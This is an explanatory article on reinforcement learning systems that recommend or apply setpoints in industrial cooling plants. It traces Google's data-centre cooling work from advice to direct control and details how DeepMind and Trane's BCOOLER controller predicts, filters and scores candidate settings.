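# Reinforcement learning systems that advise human operators in industrial control

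## What does it mean for a learned controller to advise an operator?

In most industrial plants, people or fixed rules choose settings such as how cold the water leaving a chiller should be or how much air a boiler should get. A learned controller can instead read the plant's sensors and work out settings that should use less energy. It is trained by reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which software learns from the consequences of actions. The controller is an advisory system if its settings take effect only when an operator, the person who runs the equipment and is responsible for it, applies them. Sending the settings to the equipment without a person applying them is direct control. Google has used both to cool its data centres, and engineers in China have introduced learned controllers at coal-fired power plants.

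Suppose a cooling plant is running on a mild evening. Sensors report the outdoor temperature, the water temperatures and flows, and the power each machine draws. The software compares possible settings and suggests lowering the temperature of the water leaving the cooling towers from 74°F to 70°F. The operator may refuse, perhaps knowing that a tower fan is due for repair, or may enter the new value. If the operator enters it, local controllers speed up the tower fans until the water reaches 70°F. The chiller's compressor then draws less power because the cooler water reduces the work it has to do, and some minutes later the sensors show whether total power use fell. The software uses those readings for its next suggestion, and they are added to the record it learns from. If the operator refuses, the plant stays at 74°F, and the record shows only how it performs at that setting.

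### The layers of control

The operator in this example never touched a fan, but changed a setpoint, which is a target value that a local controller tries to hold. Skogestad (2023), in *Advanced control using decomposition and simple elements*, describes process plants as a stack of layers connected by setpoints. The regulatory layer at the bottom moves valves, pumps and fans to keep temperatures, pressures, flows and levels at their setpoints. It usually uses PID (proportional-integral-derivative) controllers, which compute a correction from the present error, the accumulated error and the error's rate of change. The supervisory layer above it chooses many of those setpoints and keeps the plant within its limits. Some plants have an optimisation layer on top, which minimises the cost of raw materials and energy minus the revenue from products.

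The split works because the layers run at different speeds. The regulatory layer acts within seconds, according to *Machine Learning for Process Control of (Bio)Chemical Processes* (2023). Skogestad's rule of thumb is that each layer should respond 4 to 10 times more slowly than the one below. A simple loop covers 63.2% of the distance to a new setpoint in one time constant and 98.2% in four, so a ratio of 4 gives the lower layer time to practically settle before the upper layer moves again. At a ratio of about 3 or less, the layers start to interfere with each other and control gets worse. With a ratio of 4, software that changes setpoints every five minutes suits loops with a time constant of up to about 75 seconds.

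*From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (Haghighat Damavandi, Papurello and colleagues, 2026), a review of heating, ventilation and air conditioning, lists four ways reinforcement learning can fit into this stack. It can tune a PID controller, replace it, work together with a model-based controller, or generate setpoints and schedules for the controllers below it. Advisory systems belong in the last group, because a person can review a water temperature that will hold for a while but not valve movements that happen every second.

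Skogestad notes that people often make the decisions above the regulatory layer, and that industrial plants usually have no optimisation layer. Instead, people do the economic optimisation by hand, or engineers build some of it into the control layer. An advisory system in such a plant adds a recommendation to a choice that would otherwise depend only on an operator or a set of rules.

Alarms, trips and interlocks are separate from ordinary process control, which keeps the plant within its normal operating limits. According to *Control systems*, guidance from the British safety regulator HSE, a trip detects that the plant has gone beyond its safe limits and brings it to a safe state. An interlock blocks actions that might start a hazard, whether they come from an operator or from the control system. HSE wants these protections to be sufficiently independent of the control system that one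 fault does not disable both. A learned controller that chooses setpoints should not alter them, but its failures can make them act more often, as HSE notes of failures in ordinary control. Interlocks that block dangerous settings also won't stop the controller from choosing settings that are safe but wasteful.

The operator's review of suggestions should not be counted as the same kind of protection. Where a safety function depends on a person taking the correct action on demand, HSE gives a typical failure probability of 1 in 10, and no better than 1 in 100 even with exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training. These figures concern demands such as alarms and do not measure how often an operator would miss a bad suggestion, but they are still a reason not to rely on human vetting as the final safeguard.

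### A chiller plant and its trade-offs

Many of the best-documented learned controllers run chiller plants, the systems of chillers, pumps and cooling towers that make cold water and reject heat outdoors. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes how DeepMind, Google and the equipment company Trane tested a controller named BCOOLER at two of these plants, one at a university and one at a commercial complex.

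Heat leaves the building through two loops of water. Pumps send chilled water to coils, where it absorbs heat from the indoor air, and the warmer water returns to the chiller. The chiller works like a large refrigerator, using a compressor to move heat from the chilled-water loop into the condenser-water loop. A second set of pumps carries the condenser water to the cooling towers, where fans and evaporation transfer the heat to the outdoor air. How far evaporation can cool the water depends on the wet-bulb temperature, a measure that combines the air's temperature and humidity. In cold enough weather, some plants can switch off the compressors and use outdoor air to cool the water, which engineers call free cooling.

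Reducing the power used by one machine in this chain often increases the power used by another. Running the tower fans harder uses more fan power, but it makes the condenser water colder, which reduces compressor power. The best balance depends on the load, the temperature, the humidity and the number of machines running. The best number of chillers to run also varies. In Luo and colleagues' plant data, at wet-bulb temperatures between 55 and 60°F, two chillers drew more power than one at a load of about 200 tons but less at 800 tons.

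Kilowatts per ton is a common industry measure of cooling efficiency. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) uses it to mean the energy input for each ton of cooling achieved, so lower is better. A ton is a rate of cooling, roughly 3.5 kW of heat removed. A plant at 0.7 kW per ton therefore uses one unit of electricity to remove about five units of heat.

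Data centres also report power usage effectiveness (PUE), the site's total energy use divided by the energy its computing equipment uses. A perfect score is 1. A hypothetical site that uses 1,000 kW for servers, 100 kW for cooling and 50 kW for other overheads has a PUE of 1.15. Cutting its cooling energy by 40%, the upper figure that DeepMind announced for its work at Google, would lower the PUE to 1.11 and the site's total consumption by about 3.5%. The same improvement can therefore be reported as a 40% or a 3.5% saving, so readers need to check whether a claim refers to cooling energy or total energy.

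### State, action, reward and policy

Reinforcement learning describes a problem of this sort in four terms, which Li (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning Applications*, sets out in general form. At each time step the learner receives a state, selects an action according to its policy, and gets a reward, after which the world moves to a new state. In the chiller plant of Luo and colleagues a time step lasts five minutes, and the terms mean the following:

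- The state is an array of 50 sensor readings, such as temperatures, flow rates and which machines are on.
- The action is a set of 12 choices, among them the chillers' water temperatures, the condenser-water flow and the number of pumps to run.
- The reward is the plant's energy use over the five minutes with a minus sign in front, so that using less scores higher.
- The policy is the rule that gives an action for each observed state.

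The aim is to find the policy $\pi$ with the highest expected total reward,

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^{t} r_t\right]$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, $T$ is how far ahead the sum runs, and the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. The expectation is there because weather and load are uncertain. Limits on the settings and on the plant's behaviour restrict which policies qualify.

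Summing over time matters because some actions limit what the plant can do for longer than one step. In one of these plants, a chiller could not turn on and off more than once every two hours. Switching one off saves power now but is a bad decision if the remaining chillers cannot handle the load an hour later.

The feedback also differs from that in ordinary supervised learning, where each training example includes the right answer. According to Li, a reward evaluates a decision without indicating whether it was the correct one. For example, a plant's log shows that it ran with 74°F condenser water on a certain afternoon and how many kilowatts it drew, but not which setpoint would have been best.

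### Rules, forecasts and searches

Most chiller plants run on fixed rules. Engineers write a "Sequence of Operations", which governs when each machine starts and stops and what setpoint it gets. This is also a policy, since it maps sensor readings to actions, but it changes only when somebody rewrites it. It is usually the baseline controller, which runs the plant when the learned system does not. Good rules are hard to write because there are so many possible settings. In one plant, Luo and colleagues counted on the order of 10 million combinations, even with only four values for each continuous setting. The plant's rules held the condenser-water setpoint constant, while BCOOLER, the learned controller, chose lower setpoints on average. The lower setpoints were associated with lower total power in a small set of moments that the researchers matched for weather and load.

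Model predictive control (MPC) is the established alternative to rules. The controller uses a model of how the plant responds over time to search for the sequence of actions with the best forecast. It applies the start of that sequence, then takes new measurements and repeats. In the usual industrial version, as Skogestad presents it, the best forecast stays close to given setpoints without moving the equipment too abruptly, so something else still has to supply the setpoints. Economic MPC includes the operating cost directly in the calculation. Industry has used MPC since the 1970s, chiefly in refining and petrochemicals, and Skogestad argues that the effort of obtaining and maintaining the model is a major drawback.

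Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* that MPC and reinforcement learning can address the same mathematical problem. MPC solves it afresh at each step with an explicit model. Reinforcement learning uses samples of experience, from the plant or a simulator, to learn a policy that approximates the solution. Luo and colleagues chose reinforcement learning partly to avoid having to create and maintain a detailed physical model of every building. However, standard reinforcement learning lacks the stability guarantees of classical control. This matters less for a system that only picks setpoints, because the PID loops underneath still track them.

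Not every setpoint problem needs reinforcement learning. Bloor and colleagues point out that when a process settles much faster than prices or demand change, each decision is almost independent of the others and a simpler optimiser is enough. Reinforcement learning becomes necessary when the plant and its circumstances change on similar timescales. Conventional real-time optimisation works poorly in that case because it typically waits for the plant to reach a steady state before recalculating. *Self-Optimizing Control of Continuous Processes Based on Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also describes this weakness.

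Reinforcement learning is hardest to distinguish from a prediction model combined with a search. In the second design, engineers train a network on past data to predict energy use from the current readings and a proposed setting. The software then tries many settings and keeps the one with the lowest prediction. BCOOLER works in nearly the same way. Its networks take the current state and a proposed action and predict average power over the next 15 minutes, a short horizon. A search then picks among candidate actions. Each prediction is a single number for the whole window, whereas MPC simulates the plant forward step by step.

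Luo and colleagues still have two reasons to call the system reinforcement learning. First, the number it predicts is an "action value", an estimate of what follows if the plant takes this action now and continues under its policy afterwards. Second, the system retrains every day on the results of its own choices, some of which it makes to find out what happens. Without this loop of acting and retraining, it would be a forecasting model with an optimiser attached. An operator could not tell the two apart from a suggested temperature, but only the system with the loop gathers evidence about settings the plant has rarely used.

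### Who makes the change

People can take part in this process to different degrees. At one end, the software displays a setting, and the operator judges it and enters it into the control system. Google's first system worked this way, with operators "vetting and implementing" its recommendations, in the words of Gamble and Gao. In between, the software prepares each change and makes it once the operator approves, so the operator still decides every case but does less of the work. At the other end, the software sends settings to the equipment unprompted, while the operator supervises and can take back control at any time.

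The word "recommendation" can describe either advice to an operator or direct control. Luo and colleagues use it throughout for BCOOLER's output, but once an operator had switched on AI control, the building's control system accepted the recommendations automatically. People could withdraw that permission whenever they were uneasy. This is direct control under supervision, so the results provide little evidence about how operators treat advice.

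A plant has practical reasons to begin with advice. An advisory system only needs to read data, while direct control needs a way to send commands to the equipment, checks on those commands, and a safe way to return to the old rules. Trane's building management system had to be modified before it could switch between its own rules and an outside controller. Operators also know things that nobody has written down. The facility managers who worked with Luo and colleagues could easily tell whether a situation broke a constraint, but had great difficulty listing all the constraints in advance. When a person carries out each action, they can refuse a suggestion that breaks an unlisted constraint before it causes an incident. *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (2026) treats acceptance as a condition of industrial deployment, alongside good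 performance, and some months of watching a system's suggestions give operators a basis for judging it.

But operators have to do more work when a controller only advises. A controller on a five-minute cycle produces 288 sets of settings a day, and each of BCOOLER's sets had 12 entries. No control room would enter all of that by hand, so an advisory system has to make recommendations less often or accept that operators will skip many of them. Google's operators found that carrying out the recommendations took too much effort and supervision, and asked whether the system could do it for them.

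## What did Google's data-centre recommendation system do, and why was it automated?

The system those operators used began as a model that predicted efficiency, while people made every decision. Kava (2014) writes in *Better data centers through machine learning* that Jim Gao, an engineer on Google's data-centre team, started it as a "20 percent project", work that Google lets employees do outside their job descriptions. By 2016 it was recommending settings for operators to apply, and by 2018 a successor was sending settings directly to the cooling equipment.

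### The 2014 model

Google had already made the easier energy savings. Gao's 2014 white paper, *Machine Learning Applications for Data Center Optimization*, reported that the average PUE of the company's data centres had fallen from 1.21 in 2008 to 1.12 in 2013, but that progress was slowing. Gao hoped to find more savings in sensor data that data centres collected but rarely used except for monitoring.

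Gao's neural network predicted power usage effectiveness (PUE) from 19 inputs, including the server load, the weather, several setpoints and the number of chillers, cooling towers and pumps running. He had 184,435 readings taken at five-minute intervals, covering about two years of operation, and trained the network on 70% of them. On the test data, its predictions were off by 0.004 on average, or about 0.4% at a PUE of 1.1.

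That figure probably overstates the model's accuracy. Gao shuffled the readings before splitting them into training and test data, so the model could be tested on a reading from 2:05 pm after training on those from 2:00 and 2:10, when the plant and the weather were almost the same. Predicting a month left out of the training data would have been harder. Gao warned that errors grew above a PUE of 1.14, where he had few examples, and advised operators to use their own judgement about the predictions.

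Changes to a real plant give better evidence. The model predicted that raising the setpoint for water leaving the cooling towers by 3°F would lower PUE by about 0.005. Staff made the change, along with a matching one to the chilled-water setpoint, and Gao compared three weeks of operation with a year and a half at the lower temperature, keeping only periods with similar server load and wet-bulb temperature. PUE was about 0.005 lower when the towers did all the cooling. It did not improve when chillers were also running, because at this site they start only once the towers are at full capacity. (Warmer water helped here because, with no compressor running, making the water colder only costs fan power.)

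On another occasion, Google had to move about 40% of a site's server traffic elsewhere for several days during electrical work. The local team used simulations and its own experience to choose settings that lowered PUE by about 0.02. The model could estimate the effect of a proposed change, but people still had to think of the change and make it. The model also helped staff discover that some natural gas meters were reporting in the wrong units, after actual PUE rose 0.02 to 0.1 above the prediction.

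The Register (2014) pointed out that neural networks dated from the 1960s and that Google was not the first to apply them to data-centre monitoring.

Gao also acknowledged that PUE is a ratio and does not measure total energy use. Suppose a site uses 1,000 kW for computing and 120 kW for everything else, a PUE of 1.12. Letting the servers run warmer saves 5 kW of cooling but makes the fans inside the servers draw 20 kW more, which counts as computing power. PUE falls to about 1.113, yet the site now uses 1,135 kW instead of 1,120 kW. A system that optimises PUE alone would count this change as an improvement.

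### The 2016 recommendations

DeepMind researchers joined the work in the months before July 2016, and the software began to propose settings. In *DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%*, Evans and Gao (2016) describe training an ensemble of neural networks (a group of models that all learn the same task) to predict the average future PUE. The training data were recorded temperatures, power, pump speeds and setpoints. They trained two more ensembles to predict the data centre's temperature and pressure over the next hour.

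The additional predictions were for checking the recommendations. For example, slowing a pump might reduce the predicted PUE but leave too little water pressure to cool the servers. The pressure ensemble could predict this before anyone slowed the pump.

Evans, Gao and colleagues (2018), in *Optimizing Data Center Controls Using Neural Networks*, describe the method in more detail. This is a patent application that Google filed in January 2017, and it covers many possible designs, so it does not prove which one ran in the data centre. In outline, the software works as follows:

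1. It reads the sensors and lists possible combinations of settings. One combination might include a cooling-tower setpoint of 68 degrees, a pump speed of 500 rpm and 10 cooling units running.
2. It predicts the temperature and pressure that would follow from each combination, and discards any that would break a limit.
3. Each network in the main ensemble predicts the PUE for the combinations that remain.
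4. The software ranks them and either shows the best one to an operator, perhaps once an hour, or applies it automatically.

The list can be very long. The inventors give the example of a valve whose position varies from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05, which gives 21 possible values. Five settings with 21 values each would make about 4 million combinations, far more than a person could compare.

The ranking can also take account of how much the networks disagree. Each one learns from a different random sample of the records, so their predictions tend to diverge where the records offer little evidence. In its cautious mode, the software scores each combination as

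$$\text{score} = \bar{p} + \lambda s$$

where $\bar{p}$ is the average predicted PUE, $s$ is the standard deviation of the networks' predictions, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty for disagreement. The lowest score wins. Suppose one combination has an average of 1.100 and a standard deviation of 0.010, and another has 1.104 and 0.002. With $\lambda = 1$ they score 1.110 and 1.106, so the software recommends the combination with the slightly worse average because the networks agree about it. To explore, it subtracts the disagreement instead, which favours the less certain combination and produces data about it.

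### What the 40% and 15% mean

Evans and Gao reported a 40% reduction in the energy used for cooling. They described this as a maximum near the start of their post ("up to 40 percent") but later wrote that it was achieved "consistently". They equated the 40% reduction with a 15% reduction in PUE overhead, the part of PUE above 1. The second figure is smaller because overhead also includes electrical losses and other inefficiencies that better cooling does not remove.

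They did not give the test site's PUE, but Google's 2013 average was 1.12. At that PUE, the overhead is 0.12, and cutting it by 15% would lower PUE by 0.018, to 1.102. If computing energy stayed the same, total energy would fall by 0.018 / 1.12, or 1.6%.

If a 40% cut in cooling removes 15% of the overhead, cooling must account for 0.15 / 0.40, or 37.5%, of the overhead. In the earlier example of a site with a PUE of 1.15, cooling was two-thirds of the overhead, so the same 40% cut saved more than twice as much of the total.

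Some journalists misread the 15% figure. eWeek's *Google Taps AI to Cut Energy Used to Cool Its Data Centers* (2016) reported a 15% reduction in overall energy usage. At a PUE of 1.12, a site that uses 1,000 kW for computing uses 1,120 kW in total, and 15% of that is 168 kW. The entire overhead is 120 kW, so even eliminating it would not save 168 kW. Data Centre Magazine (2026) described the result as a 15% improvement in PUE. That would lower 1.12 to 0.95, which is impossible because a site's total energy cannot be less than the energy its computers use.

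The published evidence for the 40% figure is thin. Evans and Gao showed one graph, from what they called a typical day of testing at a live data centre. PUE dropped sharply when the recommendations were switched on, stayed low, and jumped back up when they were switched off. Weather is unlikely to cause such abrupt changes, so the graph is reasonable evidence that the recommendations lowered PUE that day.

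This one-day test is much weaker evidence for the size of the saving over a year. In Gao's 2014 analysis, the energy content of the outdoor air had the largest effect on PUE, followed by the computing load. One day covers only a narrow range of both. Evans and Gao did not report how many days they tested, how they chose this one or how often operators followed the recommendations. They promised to explain their method in an upcoming publication. Neither the patent application, which describes possible methods, nor Gamble and Gao's 2018 announcement reports the trial.

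### Why operators wanted it automated

Operators told the developers that they had learned some new practices from the system. Gamble and Gao give the example of spreading the cooling load over more equipment instead of less. Gao's 2014 model had already predicted that running more cooling towers would lower PUE, although running more chillers would raise it. Once operators had learned a practice like this, they could keep using it without further recommendations.

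The operators complained about the effort and supervision that the recommendations required, and so asked for automation. The patent application gives hourly recommendations as an example and lists five kinds of cooling setting that the software might choose. If all five changed every hour, operators would have to check and enter roughly 120 values a day, and the best values would keep changing with the weather and the load.

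The developers reported the operators' verdict publicly in a single sentence of the post announcing the automated system. They did not support it with a survey, a count of rejected recommendations or a measure of the time the recommendations took. The request may not have been the only reason for automating. The January 2017 patent application already covered applying settings without human interaction, though applicants usually claim as many variants as they can. According to the European Patent Office's *Integrating Machine Learning into Control Systems* (2020), the first filing for a separate system, which passes settings from a machine-learning model to a facility's controls, was in April 2017, nine months after Google announced the recommendations.

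Even so, the complaint is believable, and it matters for advisory systems in general. The operators found the advice useful but did not want to spend their shifts carrying it out.

### Direct control in 2018

Every five minutes, the new system's cloud software took a snapshot of the cooling plant, predicted the effects of possible actions and sent the selected actions to the data centre. The local control system checked the settings and applied them. Operators supervised the system and could switch back to the old rules at any time, which was one of eight safety mechanisms Google described. By August 2018, the system was running at several data centres.

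Gamble and Gao reported that efficiency, measured in kilowatts per ton, was 12% better than the historical baseline at launch and about 30% better nine months later. On the illustrative site with a PUE of 1.12, where cooling is 37.5% of the overhead, a 30% cut in cooling energy would lower PUE to about 1.107 and total energy by 1.2%.

The 40% figure for advice is a reduction in cooling energy in a test at one site, while the 30% figure for direct control is a change in energy per unit of cooling, compared with past operation, so the two don't show that direct control saved less. Google had also confined the automated system to a narrower range of settings, giving up some savings for safety and reliability.

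The results also do not show that automation did better than advice. Gamble and Gao describe the baseline as performance before AI control, but do not say whether it included periods when operators were following recommendations. If it did, the 12% at launch was an improvement over operators with advice. Otherwise, the advisory system might have achieved some or all of that 12% too. Google could have settled this by alternating between advice and automation at the same site, but it published no such comparison.

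The rise from 12% to 30% is also difficult to interpret. Gamble and Gao attribute it to additional data, and their graph shows training examples growing from about 12 million to over 80 million as performance improved. But other changes during the period graphed, September 2017 to July 2018, could also have contributed. Winter began soon after launch, and cold air reduces the energy needed for cooling. Staff may have repaired equipment, or the system may have started work at sites with more room for improvement. The performance line is a trailing twelve-month average, which would smooth out seasonal effects if it covered a full year of AI control, but the system had been in place for only months. Gamble and Gao do not explain whether or how they adjusted for weather or load. Running an early version of the model on alternate days with the latest one would have been a better test of their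 explanation.

One operator, Dan Fuenffinger, praised the system for learning to use winter conditions to make colder water than normal. His account is useful because he worked closely with it, but he was not an independent judge. Justia's *Patents by Inventor Jim Gao* lists a Daniel Fuenffinger among the inventors on the patent for direct control.

### Was it reinforcement learning?

Neither Google's 2016 announcement about data-centre cooling nor its 2018 one uses the term "reinforcement learning", though people often describe all of the cooling work that way. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, declines to count it as a confirmed case unless a public primary source shows that the controller used reinforcement learning and not predictive control. Somewhat inconsistently, the same section mentions "earlier reinforcement learning" for Google's data centres.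 It is still fair to ask for a primary source, and the answer differs between the two systems.

The label "reinforcement learning" is doubtful for the 2016 system. Software can qualify if it learns from the results of its suggestions, even when people carry them out. But Evans and Gao describe networks that learned from historical data to predict PUE, which is supervised learning, and they do not mention retraining on the results of recommendations. In the patent application, Evans and colleagues write that the models use supervised learning and, in the next sentence, that they contain a "reinforcement learning loop" with a reward signal. They describe retraining on results only as an option. The safest description of what Google is known to have run in 2016 is a forecasting model with a search on top.

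The evidence that the 2018 system used reinforcement learning is stronger. The abstract of the direct-control patent mentions a model trained "e.g., using reinforcement learning", which shows that the inventors considered it but not that they used it. Luo and colleagues call the core algorithm of their BCOOLER controller "similar to the one used" in Google's data centres, and cite the 2018 announcement. They were in a position to know, because they worked at DeepMind, Google and Trane, and a Jerry Luo is listed among the inventors on the direct-control patent. They say they had to adapt the algorithm because BCOOLER controlled several chillers, which meant many more possible actions and constraints, and because cooling demand varied more than in a data centre.

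Systems described as "similar" could still differ in ways that matter here, such as whether the data-centre version also explored on purpose. But if BCOOLER counts as reinforcement learning, the 2018 system probably does too. Rawat accepts BCOOLER as a case, so the remaining disagreement is about how much weight to give a brief statement by people close to the work.

### How the system runs now

The 2018 announcement appears to be Google's latest detailed public account of the system. In 2022, Luo and colleagues still referred to an algorithm controlling the cooling in Google's data centres, but did not say how many sites used it or what operators did.

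In January 2026, however, Data Centre Magazine reported that the system "now makes recommendations that human operators review and implement", with plans for more automation. The magazine was probably repeating old information, since the savings it reported were those of 2016 and its description matches the system of that year. If the report were accurate, Google would have gone back to the arrangement its operators had asked to move away from. Some Google sites may still use recommendations, but the article names none and cites no new statement from the company.

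## How is sensor data turned into a suggested setting?

Luo and colleagues describe BCOOLER, a system closely related to Google's data-centre system, in enough detail to trace one decision from sensor readings to settings. The building management system applied BCOOLER's settings automatically, but the water temperature would be calculated the same way if a person entered it. The method can therefore be used in advisory systems, with some changes to its timing.

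### The problem BCOOLER solves

Every five minutes BCOOLER receives 50 sensor readings, which the engineers selected from 176 available ones, and has to return values for 12 settings. At one of the two sites these included a water temperature for each chiller (40 to 52°F), the flow of condenser water (700 to 5,400 gallons per minute) and the number of cooling towers to run (one to three). Luo and colleagues write the problem as the objective given earlier with two kinds of limit added:

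$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^{t} r_t\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad x \le a_t \le y \;\text{ for all } t, \qquad c_s(s_t, \dots, s_{T_c}) \le u$$

The symbols have these meanings:

- As before, $\pi$ is the policy, $\mathbb{E}_{\pi}$ is the expected value under it, $r_t$ is the reward (minus the energy used in step $t$), $\gamma$ is the discount factor and $T$ is how far ahead energy use counts.
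- $a_t$ stands for the 12 settings at step $t$, and $x$ and $y$ are their lowest and highest permitted values.
- $s_t$ stands for the 50 readings at step $t$. The function $c_s$ turns a run of future readings into one number, such as the highest temperature among them. That number must not exceed the limit $u$, and $T_c$ is how far ahead the limit applies.

The condition on $a_t$ is an action constraint, a limit on the settings themselves. Software can check it before the settings take effect by comparing them with $x$ and $y$. The condition on $c_s$ is an observation constraint, a limit on what the plant does afterwards. For example, the water in the main supply pipe might have to stay at or below 45°F. BCOOLER chooses the settings before the readings needed to check this constraint exist, so it has to predict them.

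### Predicting the next 15 minutes

BCOOLER makes its predictions with an ensemble of ten neural networks. Each network takes the 50 current sensor readings and the 12 settings of one candidate action. It predicts the plant's average power over the next 15 minutes, along with the 24 quantities that have limits, such as the supply-water temperature. The engineers divided each network into parts that receive only the inputs relevant to their outputs. For example, a water flow depends mostly on its own setpoint and a few nearby readings, while energy use depends on almost every setting.

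The networks learn from what happened after past decisions. Suppose that in the three five-minute steps after one decision, the plant drew 510, 495 and 480 kW and the supply water reached 44.1, 44.6 and 44.4°F. The network should have predicted the average power, 495 kW, and the highest temperature, 44.6°F. It predicts the highest temperature because an average could hide a brief breach of the limit. For quantities with a lower limit, it predicts the minimum instead.

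Luo and colleagues preferred this fixed horizon to the usual discounted sum partly because facility managers found it easier to understand. The difference is clear from a system that does use discounting. Ali, Rehman and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Valves*, describe a learned controller for cooling valves in hotels, which also works in five-minute steps. Its discount factor is 0.98, so a reward an hour from now counts about 78% as much as one now, and later rewards count for less and less without ever dropping out. A manager can compare a forecast of 495 kW over 15 minutes with a power meter. No meter shows a discounted sum. (The hotel controller has so far run only in shadow mode, which means that the software logs its choices and nothing applies them.)

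There were also technical reasons not to use the main alternative, temporal-difference learning. This method adds the reward from one step to the network's own estimate of everything that follows, instead of using the whole recorded outcome. Computing that estimate requires finding the action the policy would choose next, which BCOOLER does by searching through about 100,000 candidates. A month of data contains roughly 10,000 examples, so one pass would need about a billion evaluations for each network. Temporal-difference methods are also awkward for predicting maximum and minimum values, which BCOOLER needs for its limits.

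An advisory system would need a longer horizon than 15 minutes. BCOOLER could correct a poor choice five minutes later, but an operator who enters new settings once an hour leaves them in place for that hour. A setting might keep the water below 45°F for the first 15 minutes and then let it rise above the limit. Google's patent application pairs hourly recommendations with forecasts that can also cover an hour. Evans and colleagues also describe predicting efficiency over a whole day, assuming good decisions in each hour that follows, so that the software can choose a setting that is less efficient for the next hour but more efficient over the day.

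### Searching through the candidates

At each step, BCOOLER first builds a list of possible actions. It turns each continuous setting into a handful of values, most of them close to the current one and a few further away, so that it can make fine adjustments or large changes. It then combines these with the options for equipment such as pumps and towers. To limit the number of combinations, it applies the action constraints along the way, dropping forbidden values of one setting before moving on to the next. If more than 100,000 combinations remain, it keeps a random sample of about that size.

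The networks then evaluate every candidate, and BCOOLER discards any predicted to breach an observation constraint, scores the rest, and picks one. With ten networks and 100,000 candidates, this takes a million evaluations, and the answer has to be ready within a minute. Sometimes no candidates remain, because of a bug or because the constraints conflict. BCOOLER then returns control to the plant's ordinary rules. An advisory system could instead show no suggestion.

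Many reinforcement learning systems avoid this search by training a policy network that maps the readings directly to settings. This is much faster, but Luo and colleagues found it difficult to build a policy network whose outputs satisfied all the constraints. They would have had to add the constraints to the reward and tune each one's weight relative to energy use.

*A Receding Horizon Reinforcement Learning Framework for Campus Chiller Energy Management* (2025), a case study from an Australian university, uses this other approach. Its controller uses proximal policy optimisation, a method that improves a policy network in small steps. Experts' knowledge of the plant determined the priority of the constraints. The learner gets a large negative reward until it meets each hard constraint, and reducing power use has the lowest priority. Ali and colleagues' controller also has a policy network,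 but it sets one valve at a time, between 0 and 100%, so a simple rule can keep each setting within bounds.

A search also makes limits easier to change. If a facility manager lowers the maximum temperature from 45 to 44°F, BCOOLER's networks don't need retraining, because the software applies the limit only when it discards candidates. A policy network trained with penalties for exceeding 45°F would probably need more training.

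The search concentrates on values near the current settings, so the software needs accurate values for them. Under direct control, they are normally the ones it last sent. In an advisory system, the operator may have refused the last suggestion or entered something else, so the search has to start from the settings actually in use. The training record also has to contain these settings rather than the suggested ones. Ali and colleagues use the last executed command for both, whoever issued it.

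### Scoring under uncertainty

Like Google's earlier method, BCOOLER treats disagreement among its networks as a measure of uncertainty. The ten networks have the same structure, but each starts training from different random values and receives the records in a different order. BCOOLER uses the standard deviation of their predictions twice. A candidate passes an upper limit $u$ only if

$$\mu_c + \alpha\sigma_c \le u$$

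where $\mu_c$ is the networks' average prediction for the constrained quantity, $\sigma_c$ is the standard deviation and $\alpha$ is the penalty weight. Among the candidates that pass, BCOOLER normally picks the one with the lowest $\mu_E + \alpha\sigma_E$, which is the cautious score from Google's patent application, applied to energy use instead of PUE. Luo and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 1.

Suppose the supply water must not exceed 45°F and three candidates are left. The numbers are invented, and energy use appears as average power.

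| Candidate | Predicted power (kW) | Predicted peak temperature (°F) | Temperature with margin (°F) | Cautious score | Exploring score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 500 ± 5 | 44.0 ± 0.3 | 44.3 | 505 | 495 |
| B | 470 ± 50 | 44.0 ± 0.3 | 44.3 | 520 | 420 |
| C | 460 ± 5 | 44.9 ± 0.4 | 45.3 | removed | removed |

C has the lowest predicted power, and its average predicted temperature is within the limit. But adding the margin raises that temperature to 45.3°F, which is over the limit, so BCOOLER removes C. It then ranks A ahead of B, with scores of 505 and 520 (lower is better). B's average predicted power is 30 kW lower than A's, but its score is higher because the networks' predictions for B vary so much.

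The result depends on $\alpha$, a weight that engineers chose. B would have won with $\alpha$ above 0.25 and below about 0.67. At 0.25 or less, C would have passed the temperature check and beaten both A and B. An operator who sees only "A" on a screen cannot tell that a cautious choice of $\alpha$ ruled out a probable saving of 30 kW.

Gamble and Gao describe a stricter approach in Google's 2018 system, which eliminated low-confidence actions. With a cut-off of ±20 kW, for example, that system would eliminate B regardless of its average. BCOOLER, which applies a penalty instead, would choose B if its average fell below 455 kW.

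The spread of an ensemble does not measure the risk from variation that the sensors can't explain. For example, the same settings might lead to a peak of 44.5°F on some afternoons and 45.5°F on others, depending on when a large hall fills with people, which no sensor records. With enough data, all ten networks will predict about 45.0°F and hardly disagree, so the candidate could pass the check even though it breaks the limit half the time. Collecting more data would not reduce this variation between afternoons.

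### Exploration, and asking an operator to agree to it

If BCOOLER always picked the setting with the best cautious score, its daily retraining would add little evidence about B. The networks' predictions for B would continue to differ, and the penalty would keep excluding it. BCOOLER therefore explores in 5% of its decisions, about 14 of the 288 in a day, by subtracting the uncertainty from the predicted energy instead of adding it. B then has a score of 420, compared with 495 for A.

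Even then BCOOLER does not automatically take the lowest score. It draws a candidate at random, with probability

$$P(a_i) = \frac{e^{-\beta g_i}}{\sum_j e^{-\beta g_j}}$$

where $g_i$ is the exploring score of candidate $a_i$, and a larger $\beta$ favours low scores more strongly. With $\beta$ at 0.01, the value in Luo and colleagues' settings, and scores in kilowatts, B would come up 68% of the time and A 32%.

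BCOOLER removes C before the draw, so C cannot be chosen. This keeps exploration within the predicted limits, but BCOOLER therefore explores uncertain energy use much more readily than uncertain temperatures. A setting whose effect on temperature is very uncertain fails the check, so the plant does not try it and the networks get no direct evidence about it.

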